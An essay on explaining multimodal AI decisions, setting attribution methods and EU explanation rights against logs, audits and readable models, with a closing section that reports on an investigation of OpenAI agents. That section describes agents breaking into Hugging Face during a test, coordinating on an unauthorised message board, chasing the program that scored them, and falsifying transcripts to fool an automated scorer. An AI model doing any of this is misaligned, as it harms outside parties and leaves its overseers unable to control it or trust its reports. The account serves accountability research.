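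InterSHAP measures how much of a model's behaviour comes from interactions between modalities. According to *MSCR* (2026), it first isolates each modality's own effect by subtracting its interactions with the others from its Shapley value. In the triage case, that leaves 0.10 for the X-ray, 0.20 for the note and 0.30 for their interaction, so the interaction accounts for 50 per cent of the total.

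Swift and colleagues used a version of InterSHAP on models that predict how long patients with a type of brain tumour will survive. The models combine microscope images of the tumour with measurements of gene activity. For each patient, they ran a model four times, as in the triage table. Interactions accounted for only 3.0 to 4.8 per cent across the four designs they compared, and even a design that multiplies the two modalities together reached 3.7 per cent. The three more accurate designs had no more interaction than the least accurate one, which suggests that they improved by making better use of each modality rather than by combining them in new ways.

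The formula matters when comparing such percentages. Swift and colleagues print one that uses half of the interaction and doesn't first subtract the interaction from the Shapley values. For the triage decision, it would give $0.15 / (0.25 + 0.35 + 0.15)$, or 20 per cent, instead of 50. The formula that gives 50 per cent might roughly double their results for the tumour models, but they would still be small.

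Other measurements from 2026 are also low. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 5.8 per cent on a humour-detection dataset and 1.3 per cent on hospital records, rising to 7.3 and 2.5 per cent with training intended to encourage interactions. *InfMasking* (2026) reports a larger change on one dataset, from 0.25 to 8.91 per cent. The triage case's 50 per cent is much higher than the figures researchers have measured, so Agarwal's warning about missed interactions may matter less for many current models than he suggests.

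There are two reasons not to dismiss interactions between modalities. In the tumour study, separate networks processed the images and the gene data before the models combined them, and Swift and colleagues note that this may have removed interactions. The reported figures are also averages, while a patient or a court cares about one decision. For the least accurate tumour model, the average for interactions was 4.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 4.7, mostly because patients differed, so a few of them could have had much higher values.

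A single percentage doesn't show which parts of the inputs interacted. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) calculates an interaction for every pair of an image patch and a word. It uses the same four-term difference as in the triage case, averages it over many random selections of the other patches and words, and halves it. In the resulting grid, a positive number means that the patch and the word together contributed more than the sum of their separate contributions, and a negative number means that they contributed less. For the triage system, the grid could show whether "no fever" interacted with the lower left lung or with an empty corner of the image.

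The signs are harder to interpret. Wang and Wang asked one model whether both dogs in a photograph were white, and it correctly answered "no". The interaction with the question was positive for the brown dog and negative for the white dog. They interpret the negative values as helpful, because the white dog might otherwise have supported a "yes". In another case, a model misdiagnosed a rare disease from a photograph of a face, and they attribute the error to the negative values around the eyes and mouth. Both interpretations are reasonable, but they rely on knowing the right answer, which the nurse doesn't have.

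### From a recording to an excerpt people can hear

An AI's use of sound is harder to explain than its use of images. The software usually turns a recording, such as a cough, into a spectrogram, a picture with time running from left to right and pitch from bottom to top. It cuts the recording into short, overlapping slices and calculates how strong each frequency is in each slice. A heat map can then mark which parts of the spectrogram mattered to the decision, but most people, including most nurses, couldn't make sense of it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to play the important parts aloud.

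An early method called SLIME divides the spectrogram into rectangles, each covering a span of time and a range of frequencies, and scores each one. In *audioLIME*, Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) argue that this borrows too much from image analysis. Unlike objects in a photograph, sounds that overlap don't hide one another. The parts of a single sound may also be scattered across the spectrogram. A rectangle can therefore contain parts of the cough, someone's voice and a ventilator.

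Their alternative, audioLIME, starts with source separation, in which software estimates the individual sounds that make up a mixture. For music, these might be the vocals, drums, bass and piano. audioLIME can also cut each source into time segments, so that four sources and ten segments produce 40 components. It then creates thousands of versions of the recording, each with a different selection of components switched off, and runs the model on every version. Finally, it fits a simple formula to the results:

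$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_k z_k$$

Each $z$ is 1 if a component is switched on and 0 if it is off, and its weight, $w$, estimates how much the component raises or lowers the score. This method, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one around a single case, is called LIME. The components with the highest weights become the explanation, which people can listen to because the components are sounds. When a music model labelled a song "female vocalist", the top three components were separated vocals of a woman singing.

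For the triage recording, the components might be the cough, speech and background noise. If the top component were the hum of a machine in the waiting room, the developer would hear at once that something was wrong. Haunschmid and colleagues caution that separation works for only a limited number of source types and can introduce artefacts, so the excerpt may contain noises that were not in the recording. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) also notes that audioLIME shows which component mattered but not which of its qualities did. A nurse who hears the cough played back would not know whether the model responded to its length, loudness or wetness.

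Sotirou, Lyberatos and colleagues (2024), in *MusicLIME*, extended the method to models that use both a song's recording and its lyrics. They split the recording into ten segments and four sources, treated each word of the lyrics as a component, and fitted one formula to all of them. This puts the weights for sounds and words on the same scale, unlike weights from separate explanations. For a model that identifies genres, lyrics mattered most for hip hop, sound mattered most for punk, and neither dominated for pop.

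Sotirou and colleagues also say that MusicLIME reveals how sound and lyrics interact. The formula cannot show this directly, because it gives each component one weight and has no term for a pair. Fitting it to the four triage scores, counted equally, would give weights of 0.25 for the X-ray and 0.35 for the note, the same as the Shapley values. The interaction would appear only as an error of 0.075 on each of the four scores.

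Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, avoid having to choose the components in advance. They train a second network to produce a mask, which marks each point of the spectrogram as something to keep or remove. The training minimises

$$\lambda_{in} L_{in} - \lambda_{out} L_{out} + R$$

$L_{in}$ is low if the classifier reaches the same decision as before when given only the kept part. $L_{out}$ is high if the classifier does not reach that decision from the removed part. A mask that kept the whole recording would meet both goals but explain nothing, so $R$ mainly penalizes masks that keep too much. The $\lambda$ values weight each goal.

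Many classifiers work on a compressed spectrogram that software cannot turn back into sound, so Paissan and colleagues apply the mask to the full spectrogram. The full spectrogram stores the strength of each frequency but not its phase, which is the wave's position in its cycle at a given moment. They take the phase from the original recording and reverse the calculation that produced the spectrogram to get a playable excerpt.

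Fifteen people rated such excerpts from 0 to 100 for sound quality and for how well they matched the class that the classifier had named. On five new recordings, each a mixture of two sounds, the excerpts scored 64.0 on average, compared with 50.8 for an earlier method. Extra training to make the excerpts sound more like the original recordings raised the score to 66.7, but the resulting excerpts seem to have captured less of what drove the classifier. In a separate test on similar mixtures, the classifier was more confident about the excerpt than about the full recording in 61 per cent of cases without the extra training and 38 per cent with it.

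Later methods change what the mask applies to, or do without one. *LMAC-TD* (2024) generates the excerpt directly as a sound wave to improve its quality. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) learns masks for several ways of breaking a signal into times and frequencies, because no single way suits every signal. *Listening with Attention* (2026) covers speech recognition, which would matter if the nurse dictated the note. It scores how much each moment of the recording contributed to each piece of transcribed text, so a hospital could check which sounds the software transcribed as "no fever".

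The scores for each piece of text in *Listening with Attention* always add up to 1. This suits speech recognition, where the text has to come from the recording. For the triage rating, a map whose scores had to add up to 1 would highlight some part of the cough even if the cough made no difference. Someone should check whether the recording affected the rating at all before playing the nurse the second marked as most important.

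### What stands in for a missing input

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so developers remove an input by replacing it with something like a black image, an empty note or silence. The replacement may not be neutral. A triage model could easily treat silence as a sign that the patient isn't coughing, and therefore as evidence of good health.

The choice of replacement for a missing input can change the result considerably. For one of their tumour models, Swift and colleagues measured an interaction of 3.0 per cent when they used the average over all patients, 3.5 per cent when they used another patient's data, and 12.1 per cent when they used zeros. They attribute the higher figure to the zeros being unlike anything in the training data, and warn that high values in other studies may have the same cause. Morais and Fuentes replaced segments of music with silence, but mention white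 noise or an average of the neighbouring segments as alternatives. They describe the best choice as an open problem.

In the triage case, the choice of replacement could decide a legal argument. With a black image in place of the X-ray, the score is 0.40 and the patient stays. If an average X-ray gave 0.55, the patient would go home even without their own X-ray as input. The hospital and the developer could each pick the replacement that suited them and both report their results honestly. Anyone who presents an attribution as evidence should therefore state which replacement they used, and preferably try several.

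### The cost of more parts

Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ parts of an input requires $2^n$ model runs, one for each combination of parts present or absent. Treating text, image and sound as three parts takes eight runs. Splitting the input into a total of 40 words and image patches takes about 1.1 trillion runs, or roughly 35 years at a thousand runs per second.

Researchers therefore test a random sample of the combinations. Parcalabescu and Frank use $2p+1$ combinations for $p$ parts, or 81 for 40 parts. Their method took 2 to 15 seconds per image and caption on a single graphics card, depending on the model. Scoring Wang and Wang's grid of patches and words with 128 random samples took 70 seconds per case on a laptop. Swift and colleagues gave up on scoring individual patches of their microscope images because it would have taken more than 50,000 runs per patient.

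Sampling makes the results approximate. The errors tend to cancel out over a whole dataset, but they matter for a single patient, where two runs of the same method can rank the words in a note differently. Parcalabescu and Frank used ten times as many combinations for the individual examples they show. Small datasets are also a problem. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* found the estimates too noisy to compare methods on a set of 138 examples.

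### An attribution describes the model

A Shapley value of 0.25 for the X-ray describes its contribution to the model's score, not whether the lungs were clear or whether the X-ray was a good reason to send the patient home. Attributions also reflect whatever the model has learned about patients, so they can look like medical findings. In the tumour study, patients with above-average interaction survived for a median of 34 months, compared with 114 months for the others. Swift and colleagues warn against treating this as new evidence about the disease. The interaction is calculated from the model's predictions, which already separate patients who will die sooner from those who will live longer.

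The same caution applies to a value of zero. A zero for the cough recording means that the triage score did not depend on it, but the recording may still have contained the clearest sign of pneumonia.

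## The case that combined explanations make AI decisions more accountable

People reviewing an AI decision cannot question it if they don't understand it. Supporters of combined explanations therefore argue that a picture, a sentence and a sound excerpt together make the decision more accountable than any one of them would. Four arguments support this view: each modality carries different information, different people need different formats, a second explanation can be used to check the first, and accident investigators need several kinds of evidence. However, these arguments support different kinds of explanation, and some of them conflict.

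### Images and sentences carry different information

Park and colleagues argue that pointing and writing have "complementary explanatory strengths" and that people naturally use both to explain things. Their photographs of the surfer and the clear sky, described earlier, illustrate what each does better.

A heat map can mark only what is in the image, but the sky counts as clear because of what is absent. Triage often depends on absences too, such as no fever or no shadow on the lungs, and a sentence can state these in a few words. However, a sentence about "a faint shadow" is hard to check without knowing where to look.

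Sometimes a reader needs both the visual and the written explanation to follow a single reason. One photograph in Park's dataset comes with the question "Can these people arrest someone?" The answer is yes, and the written reason is that they are Vancouver police, which a banner on their motorcycles shows. Highlighting the banner would show a reader where the evidence is, but not why it matters to the question. The written reason explains the connection but doesn't locate the evidence. To test the reason, a court would have to check that the banner is there and that police can arrest people.

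Adding text doesn't help much if the text doesn't give a reason. Park and colleagues trained one version of their model on general descriptions of images instead of explanations. Human judges rated 34.5 per cent of its sentences on VQA-X as at least as good as reasons written by people, compared with 45.1 per cent for the version trained on explanations. A heat map captioned "chest X-ray of an adult" would be a multimodal explanation by most definitions, but the nurse would learn nothing more about the rating from the caption.

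This argument is right about what each format can express. But its evidence is a few selected examples, which show that the two formats can complement each other but not how often they do. It also doesn't establish whether either format accurately reflects how the AI reached its decision.

### Different people need different formats

Developers have produced many ways to explain AI models, but *Multimodal explanations for AI-based multisensor fusion* (Braines, Preece and Harborne, 2018) argues that they have paid less attention to which modality suits a particular user and task. The paper, written for a NATO meeting on combining data from military sensors, gives three reasons why a heat map might be the wrong choice. The user's device may be unable to display it. Sending it may be a security risk, for example if the image would reveal where a camera is. It may also be too "low level" for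 someone who needs a more causal explanation.

All three reasons apply to the triage case. A nurse can't view a heat map on a pager, the hospital may not want to email a patient's X-ray to an insurer, and the patient would learn little from a coloured picture of their lungs. Sensory ability also matters, since a blind patient can't use a heat map and a deaf nurse can't use an audio excerpt of the cough.

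The hospital should therefore be able to choose a format for each person. The security example counts against giving everyone every format, because the problem there is that someone would receive the image at all. The approach Braines and colleagues propose is closer to choosing a format. It separates generating an explanation from communicating it, so the software can turn a visualisation into text for a user who needs text.

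If some things are easier to show than to state, as Park and colleagues argue, then translating an explanation into text alone may give a blind patient less information than a sighted patient gets. The hospital would have to add to the text whatever the picture conveyed, such as the position and size of the marked area.

A text translation of a heat map can also add information that the map doesn't contain. A heat map shows which regions contributed to a rating, but not why. If the text is to explain why, that information has to come from another source, such as further tests on the model. Otherwise the software is making up a likely reason. "The system relied mainly on the lower left lung" is a fair translation of a heat map, but "the system found no sign of infection in the lower left lung" adds a finding.

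Tailored formats also add to what the hospital must store for a court, which will need a copy of each version that anyone saw.

### Checking one account against another

Suppose the triage system's written reason mentions a mild cough, but the attribution shows that the recording had no effect on the score. At least one of these explanations must be wrong, and a hospital with only the written reason would not have known. This may be the most attractive argument that combined explanations improve accountability, because comparing them lets people outside the developer's company catch a false explanation without understanding the model.

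The argument works only if the two accounts come from separate processes. Imagine two methods that each name the wrong input as the main reason for a rating 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64 per cent of cases, exactly one is wrong in 32 per cent, and both are wrong in 4 per cent. They disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, so comparing them reveals most of the errors. When they agree, they are right at least 94 per cent of the time:

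$$\frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.04} \approx 0.94$$

Now suppose the software writes the second account by translating the first. The two always agree, but they are still wrong 20 per cent of the time. Their agreement provides no new evidence, although it may well make the nurse more confident.

Many combined explanations are closer to this second situation. In Park's model, the sentence and the heat map depend on the same attention map and the same answer, which is why both could support the wrong answer "vacuuming". Translating a heat map into text, as Braines and colleagues suggest, creates the same dependence. Translation works well for giving two people the same explanation in different formats, but neither format can be used to check the other. A hospital that wants both benefits needs a separate method for each.

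Even when the accounts are independent, a mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong. Both may be accurate, as when a heat map marks the lungs, a sentence cites "no fever", and the rating depended on both. A useful comparison needs accounts that address the same question, such as which input mattered most. A mismatch is also evidence of a faulty explanation, not necessarily a faulty rating. In the triage case, two faithful accounts would agree even though the patient has pneumonia.

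A mismatch between an explanation and a decision helped to expose a problem in a real dispute, which the Court of Justice of the European Union considered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, the company gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false, since the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford the contract.

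CK could compare the company's account with the operator's refusal because they came from different sources, and the comparison didn't require a second modality. Two written accounts from separate sources are a better check than a heat map and a sentence from the same source. Different modalities therefore help only if they come from independent processes.

### Accident investigators need several kinds of evidence

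After a plane crash, investigators can use both cockpit audio and flight data recordings, because neither would be enough alone. The same applies to accidents involving AI. Suppose a self-driving car with a safety driver hits a cyclist at dusk. The video shows whether the cyclist was visible, and the distance sensors show the cyclist's distance from the car at each moment. The software's records show how it classified the cyclist and when it braked. A sound recording shows whether the car warned the driver.

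Combined explanations, placed on one timeline, can distinguish between causes that would otherwise look the same. The sensors may have missed the cyclist, the software may have mistaken the cyclist for a road sign, or the driver may have ignored a warning. Each possibility suggests that a different party is responsible. In the triage case, a timeline could similarly show whether the cough recording stopped early, the nurse typed the note before taking the patient's temperature, or the nurse accepted the rating before the X-ray loaded.

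This case seems to me too strong to dismiss as a matter of presentation, but most of this material is evidence of what happened, not an explanation of the model's decision. An investigator could have the video, sensor data and sound without any heat map or written reason. The argument therefore supports keeping records in several modalities, which people who prefer records to explanations also want.

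An explanation could still show which features of the image led the software to take the cyclist for a road sign, since the recordings can show only that it did. An investigator could look for those features by changing parts of the saved video and rerunning the same version of the software. The software's own written account of its mistake is much weaker evidence, because it may be plausible without being accurate. Investigators are better placed than the nurse to use several formats, because they have weeks to compare them rather than perhaps a minute.

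### What European data protection law requires

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this is a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so that she can understand which data it used and contest the decision.

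An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the values it had given CK, and a list of scores for the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the account. The Court of Justice instead held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also held that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. It suggested that a counterfactual, which would tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough for a credit score.

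The ruling also requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the assessment the operator relied on. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much CK may see. Austria could not keep a law that excluded access to trade secrets as a general rule. In Bovens's terms, the company has to answer to a forum even when it doesn't have to tell the customer everything.

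For the triage system, the ruling is stricter about whether an explanation is true than about what form it takes. A reason that imitates what radiologists write would not meet the standard if the system had reached its rating some other way. A heat map alone probably wouldn't either, since it doesn't describe a procedure or a principle. But a single sentence such as "Without your X-ray, the system would not have rated you as low risk" might meet it.

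The patient may struggle to use this right, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The hospital would argue that the nurse made the decision. In CK's case, too, one company produced the score and another refused the contract, but a nurse who sees the patient can more plausibly be said to have made the decision. The hospital also has reason to argue this because the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions based on health data unless the patient explicitly consents or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards in either case. This argument would put more of the responsibility on the nurse.

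The GDPR requires organisations to give information in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, in plain language, but it doesn't prescribe a modality. They can reply in writing or by other means, or orally if the person asks. A recital, which helps courts interpret the law but isn't itself binding, adds that they should use visualisation "where appropriate". These provisions give some support for choosing a format that suits the person, since a blind patient can't see a heat map, but not for a general duty to combine formats.

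The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR that were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fits the triage case better. According to the *Article 86* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, it covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so a nurse's involvement doesn't rule it out. These are the systems listed in Annex III, apart from one category, and the list includes emergency patient triage. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

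Under Article 86, the patient could ask the hospital for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The article does not mention pictures, text or sound. The system's role includes what happened after it produced the rating, so to give a useful explanation the hospital would have to say that the nurse saw a low-risk rating and accepted it, which no heat map shows. Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for some decisions.

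It is less clear when patients can start using this right. The Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the 2026 Omnibus, postponed three sections of the Act until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 isn't in any of those sections, so formally the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains.

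A transitional rule in the Omnibus makes it even harder to rely on Article 86 now. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules start to apply, the Act's obligations, other than its bans, bind its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. This covers every triage system in use today, because all of them were on the market before December 2027. On the most natural reading, patients therefore cannot rely on Article 86 before then, although a court could decide otherwise.

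Some patients could wait much longer. The European Parliament and Council state in a recital that the exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model if the design stays the same. A private hospital could therefore install an unchanged triage system in 2029 and not owe its patients an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030.

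## The case that accountability should rest on records and tests instead

Even if every patient could demand an explanation, the hospital or the developer would still write it. Critics of explanations think a forum shouldn't depend on an account from the party it is judging. They would rather rely on logs of what the system and its users did, tests of how the system performs across many patients, documents on the decision to release it, and models simple enough for people to read.

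### The developer decides what the explanation shows

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations give developers exceptional power, because developers choose what information to put in them. A developer could use this power without writing anything false. Each of these sentences about the triage case could be true:

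- The system relied more on the nurse's note than on the X-ray.
- If the note had mentioned a fever, the system would not have rated you as low risk.
- We recommended a threshold of 0.50, knowing that the system would miss some patients with pneumonia.

The sentence about the note draws attention to the nurse, and the one about a fever may make the patient wonder whether they should have mentioned one. Only the sentence about the threshold reveals a choice the developer made. If the developer always left that sentence out, a test of faithfulness wouldn't detect the omission, because the other two accurately report what drove the rating.

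Lima and colleagues worry that explanations could shift blame onto the AI system. People blame someone partly for acting on bad reasons, so a system that appears to give reasons may seem to deserve blame. Developers could encourage this impression by playing up the system's role.

Blame could also shift onto the person the decision affects. Counterfactuals are supposed to help people contest a decision or get a better one next time, which suggests that they had some control over the result. Lima and colleagues consider this control largely illusory. An applicant told by a bank's system that they had too little collateral for a loan, for example, learns nothing useful. This objection applies to the type of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested might be enough for a credit score.

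The argument is mostly theoretical. Lima and colleagues cite evidence that people blame algorithms for harm whether or not the algorithms are explainable, which leaves open whether an explanation adds to the blame. They want the law to settle each party's duties in advance so that developers can't use explanations to escape theirs, but they don't want to abolish explanations.

Developers can also choose what to log, but a regulator can specify the contents of a log before a system goes on sale, when nobody knows which entries will turn out to be incriminating. The regulator could also prescribe an explanation method in advance, but would have to check that it gives faithful results for each model.

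### One explanation cannot reveal a pattern

Suppose the hospital follows up the patients that the triage system assessed and finds 500 who had pneumonia:

| Patients with pneumonia | Number | Rated low risk | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not need an interpreter | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Needed an interpreter | 100 | 15 | 15% |

The system missed patients who needed an interpreter three times as often as it missed other patients. Perhaps the nurses wrote shorter notes for them, and the model treated any symptom missing from the note as one the patient didn't have. All 15 patients could receive an accurate explanation that the note mentioned no fever, and none would have reason to suspect a pattern. Lima and colleagues cite research that found racial bias in bail algorithms and discrimination against women in online advertising. These findings are about differences between groups, which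 even a faithful explanation of one decision can't show.

An audit like this needs enough patients. If the true miss rate were 5 per cent, the chance of 15 or more misses among 100 patients would be well under one in a thousand. If only 20 patients had needed an interpreter, three misses would also make 15 per cent, but a result at least that bad would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The hospital also has to find out what happened to the patients it sent home, because the count would otherwise leave out anyone who went to a different hospital.

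None of the 15 patients can learn from the audit what happened in their own case. The system would still have missed about five of them at the 5 per cent rate, and the audit doesn't show which five. To find out about one patient, someone would have to rerun the system with a fuller note and see whether the rating changed. The patient would therefore need a counterfactual explanation as well as the audit.

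Explanations can also help auditors decide which groups to compare. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, most of them too small to test. If input attribution showed that the note mattered unusually often in the missed cases, an auditor would have a reason to look at how nurses wrote those notes, and might then think to compare groups by language. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* mainly recommends explanations of single decisions for operators and the people affected, and explanations of a whole model for developers and auditors. But it also lists counterfactuals as suitable for auditors.

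### Blame can fall on the person closest to the accident

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can serve a function similar to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and the technology keeps its good reputation.

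One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident but chose not to shut down the reactor. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

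An explanation could make this problem worse for the nurse. Elish contrasts her main cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The operators could not have known about the malfunction, except from patients who felt pain, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. A nurse who sees only a rating can also argue that they could not have known it was wrong. If the system also displays a heat map and a written reason, the hospital can reply that the nurse saw the basis for the rating and accepted it, even though looking at a coloured X-ray for a minute gives the nurse little control. Elish doesn't discuss such explanations, and only experiments or actual cases could show whether they have this effect.

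Elish's argument rests on a few well-known accidents and how the press covered them, not on court judgements. The operators in those accidents also made serious mistakes. Still, her cases show that people can have much less control than their formal responsibility suggests.

Records don't necessarily protect operators from blame. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic after its speed sensors froze, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots responded wrongly. Searchers recovered the flight recorders two years later, and the official report described a combination of causes, including poor training and the feedback that the aircraft gave the pilots. American news outlets still focused on the pilots.

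After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the public saw video of the safety driver looking down just before the collision. Media coverage soon focused on the driver as the cause. Two months later, a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, revealed that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The video was genuine, but the camera faced the driver and recorded only what the driver did.

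### What logs and documents can prove

Winfield and Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, and a draft standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, followed in 2022. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), the box would continuously record what the robot's sensors detect, what its moving parts do, and relevant information about its internal state. Each entry would have a time and date, and new entries would replace the oldest ones. A flight recorder keeps about 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. A hospital would need to keep entries much longer, since patients may not sue for months.

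A log for the triage case might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 21:04:10 | Nurse saves note: "no fever"; temperature field is empty |
| 21:06:32 | Cough recording stops after 2 of 10 seconds |
| 21:07:05 | System displays low-risk rating; score 0.80; model version 4.2 |
| 21:07:09 | Nurse selects "accept" |
| 21:07:41 | X-ray finishes loading on the nurse's screen |

If the log is authentic, it proves that the nurse accepted the rating after four seconds, before the X-ray had loaded, but it doesn't show why. The nurse may have been careless, or may have had forty patients waiting because the hospital had cut staff. The empty field doesn't prove that nobody took the patient's temperature, either. Investigators need to talk to people as well. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident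 staged with volunteers, in which investigators interviewed the person wearing the exoskeleton and the witnesses, and considered their testimony alongside data from an ethical black box.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) makes a stronger claim for these logs, arguing that a record of the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That is plausible if the robot reasons in steps that people can follow. But the triage model's internal state is a huge set of numbers, which a log can preserve but can't make understandable. The log does provide the exact inputs and model version, which investigators need to rerun the case.

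A log usually starts when someone uses the system, but many of the important decisions are made earlier. Lima and colleagues therefore support a framework called reviewability, which Cobbe, Lee and Singh proposed in 2021. Organisations would keep records from the decision to commission a system, through data collection, training and testing, to its use and any later investigation. In the triage case, these records could show who decided that nurses could discharge patients based on a rating, and who approved the system for sale after seeing its test results.

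They could also show what people knew at the time, which matters because blame usually requires knowledge. If a test report from before the sale showed that the system often missed pneumonia in patients with short notes, the developer could hardly claim not to have known. No explanation of the patient's rating could prove what the developer knew. In the Air France case, too, an important fact came from outside the cockpit. Airbus had already recognised that the speed sensors on this type of aircraft could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones.

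Tests can also protect the developer if they define failure too narrowly. Elish explains that, under its certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If a bad handover then causes an accident, only the pilot counts as having failed. A hospital could create the same problem by testing the triage model but not how nurses perform when they use it.

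### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. For triage, a readable model might be a one-page scorecard that gives points for fever, fast breathing and a shadow on the X-ray, under which only patients with fewer than three points are sent home.

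The scorecard addresses the objection about developers' control better than any log does. Its calculation is the reason for the decision, so the developer can't pick a flattering reason instead, and the nurse can check it. The scorecard also displays the threshold, so the nurse can see the trade-off between missed patients and full beds and object to it.

Many developers would reply that a simple model is less accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that unreadable models are ever necessary for high-stakes decisions, and recommends always aiming for a readable model that is just as accurate. That aim sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for X-rays and cough recordings. The scorecard relies on someone to spot the shadow. If a neural network does that instead, the part of the system most likely to miss the pneumonia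 is still unreadable.

A model that an engineer can read may also mean little to a patient. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) groups the layout of a decision tree, usually considered readable, with the weights of a neural network. It contrasts both with the type of explanation Wachter and colleagues propose, which it describes as useful and understandable to people.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

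In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was running them in a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what records can prove when an incident is too large to explain in a sentence. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

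The messages and logged actions showed who did what and when. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. To check for missing transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

The evidence about motives came from the agents' written reasoning, since a log of actions would have shown the break-in but not what the agents were thinking. The investigators had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as having expressed interest in the program that scored their test, but the investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Agents also often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. A search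 of all the transcripts found at most six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none had done so.

Supporters of records can fairly count this reasoning as a record, because the agents wrote it while they worked and not to justify themselves to investigators. But it is still the agents' own account, and it may be wrong about what drove their actions.

The record of actions wasn't fully reliable either. Agents falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts because they expected an automated scorer to check how they completed their task. They showed little interest in altering their written reasoning. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Any log therefore needs protection from the system it records, and a hospital's log also needs protection from the people whose conduct it might expose.

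The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had been deceptive. The transcripts also didn't show when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

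OpenAI kept considerable control over the investigation. It set the period that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. The seven questions the parties agreed on excluded how the agents' behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, the issues most relevant to OpenAI's responsibility. Lima and colleagues object to developers' control over explanations, but a developer that controls access to its records has much the same power.

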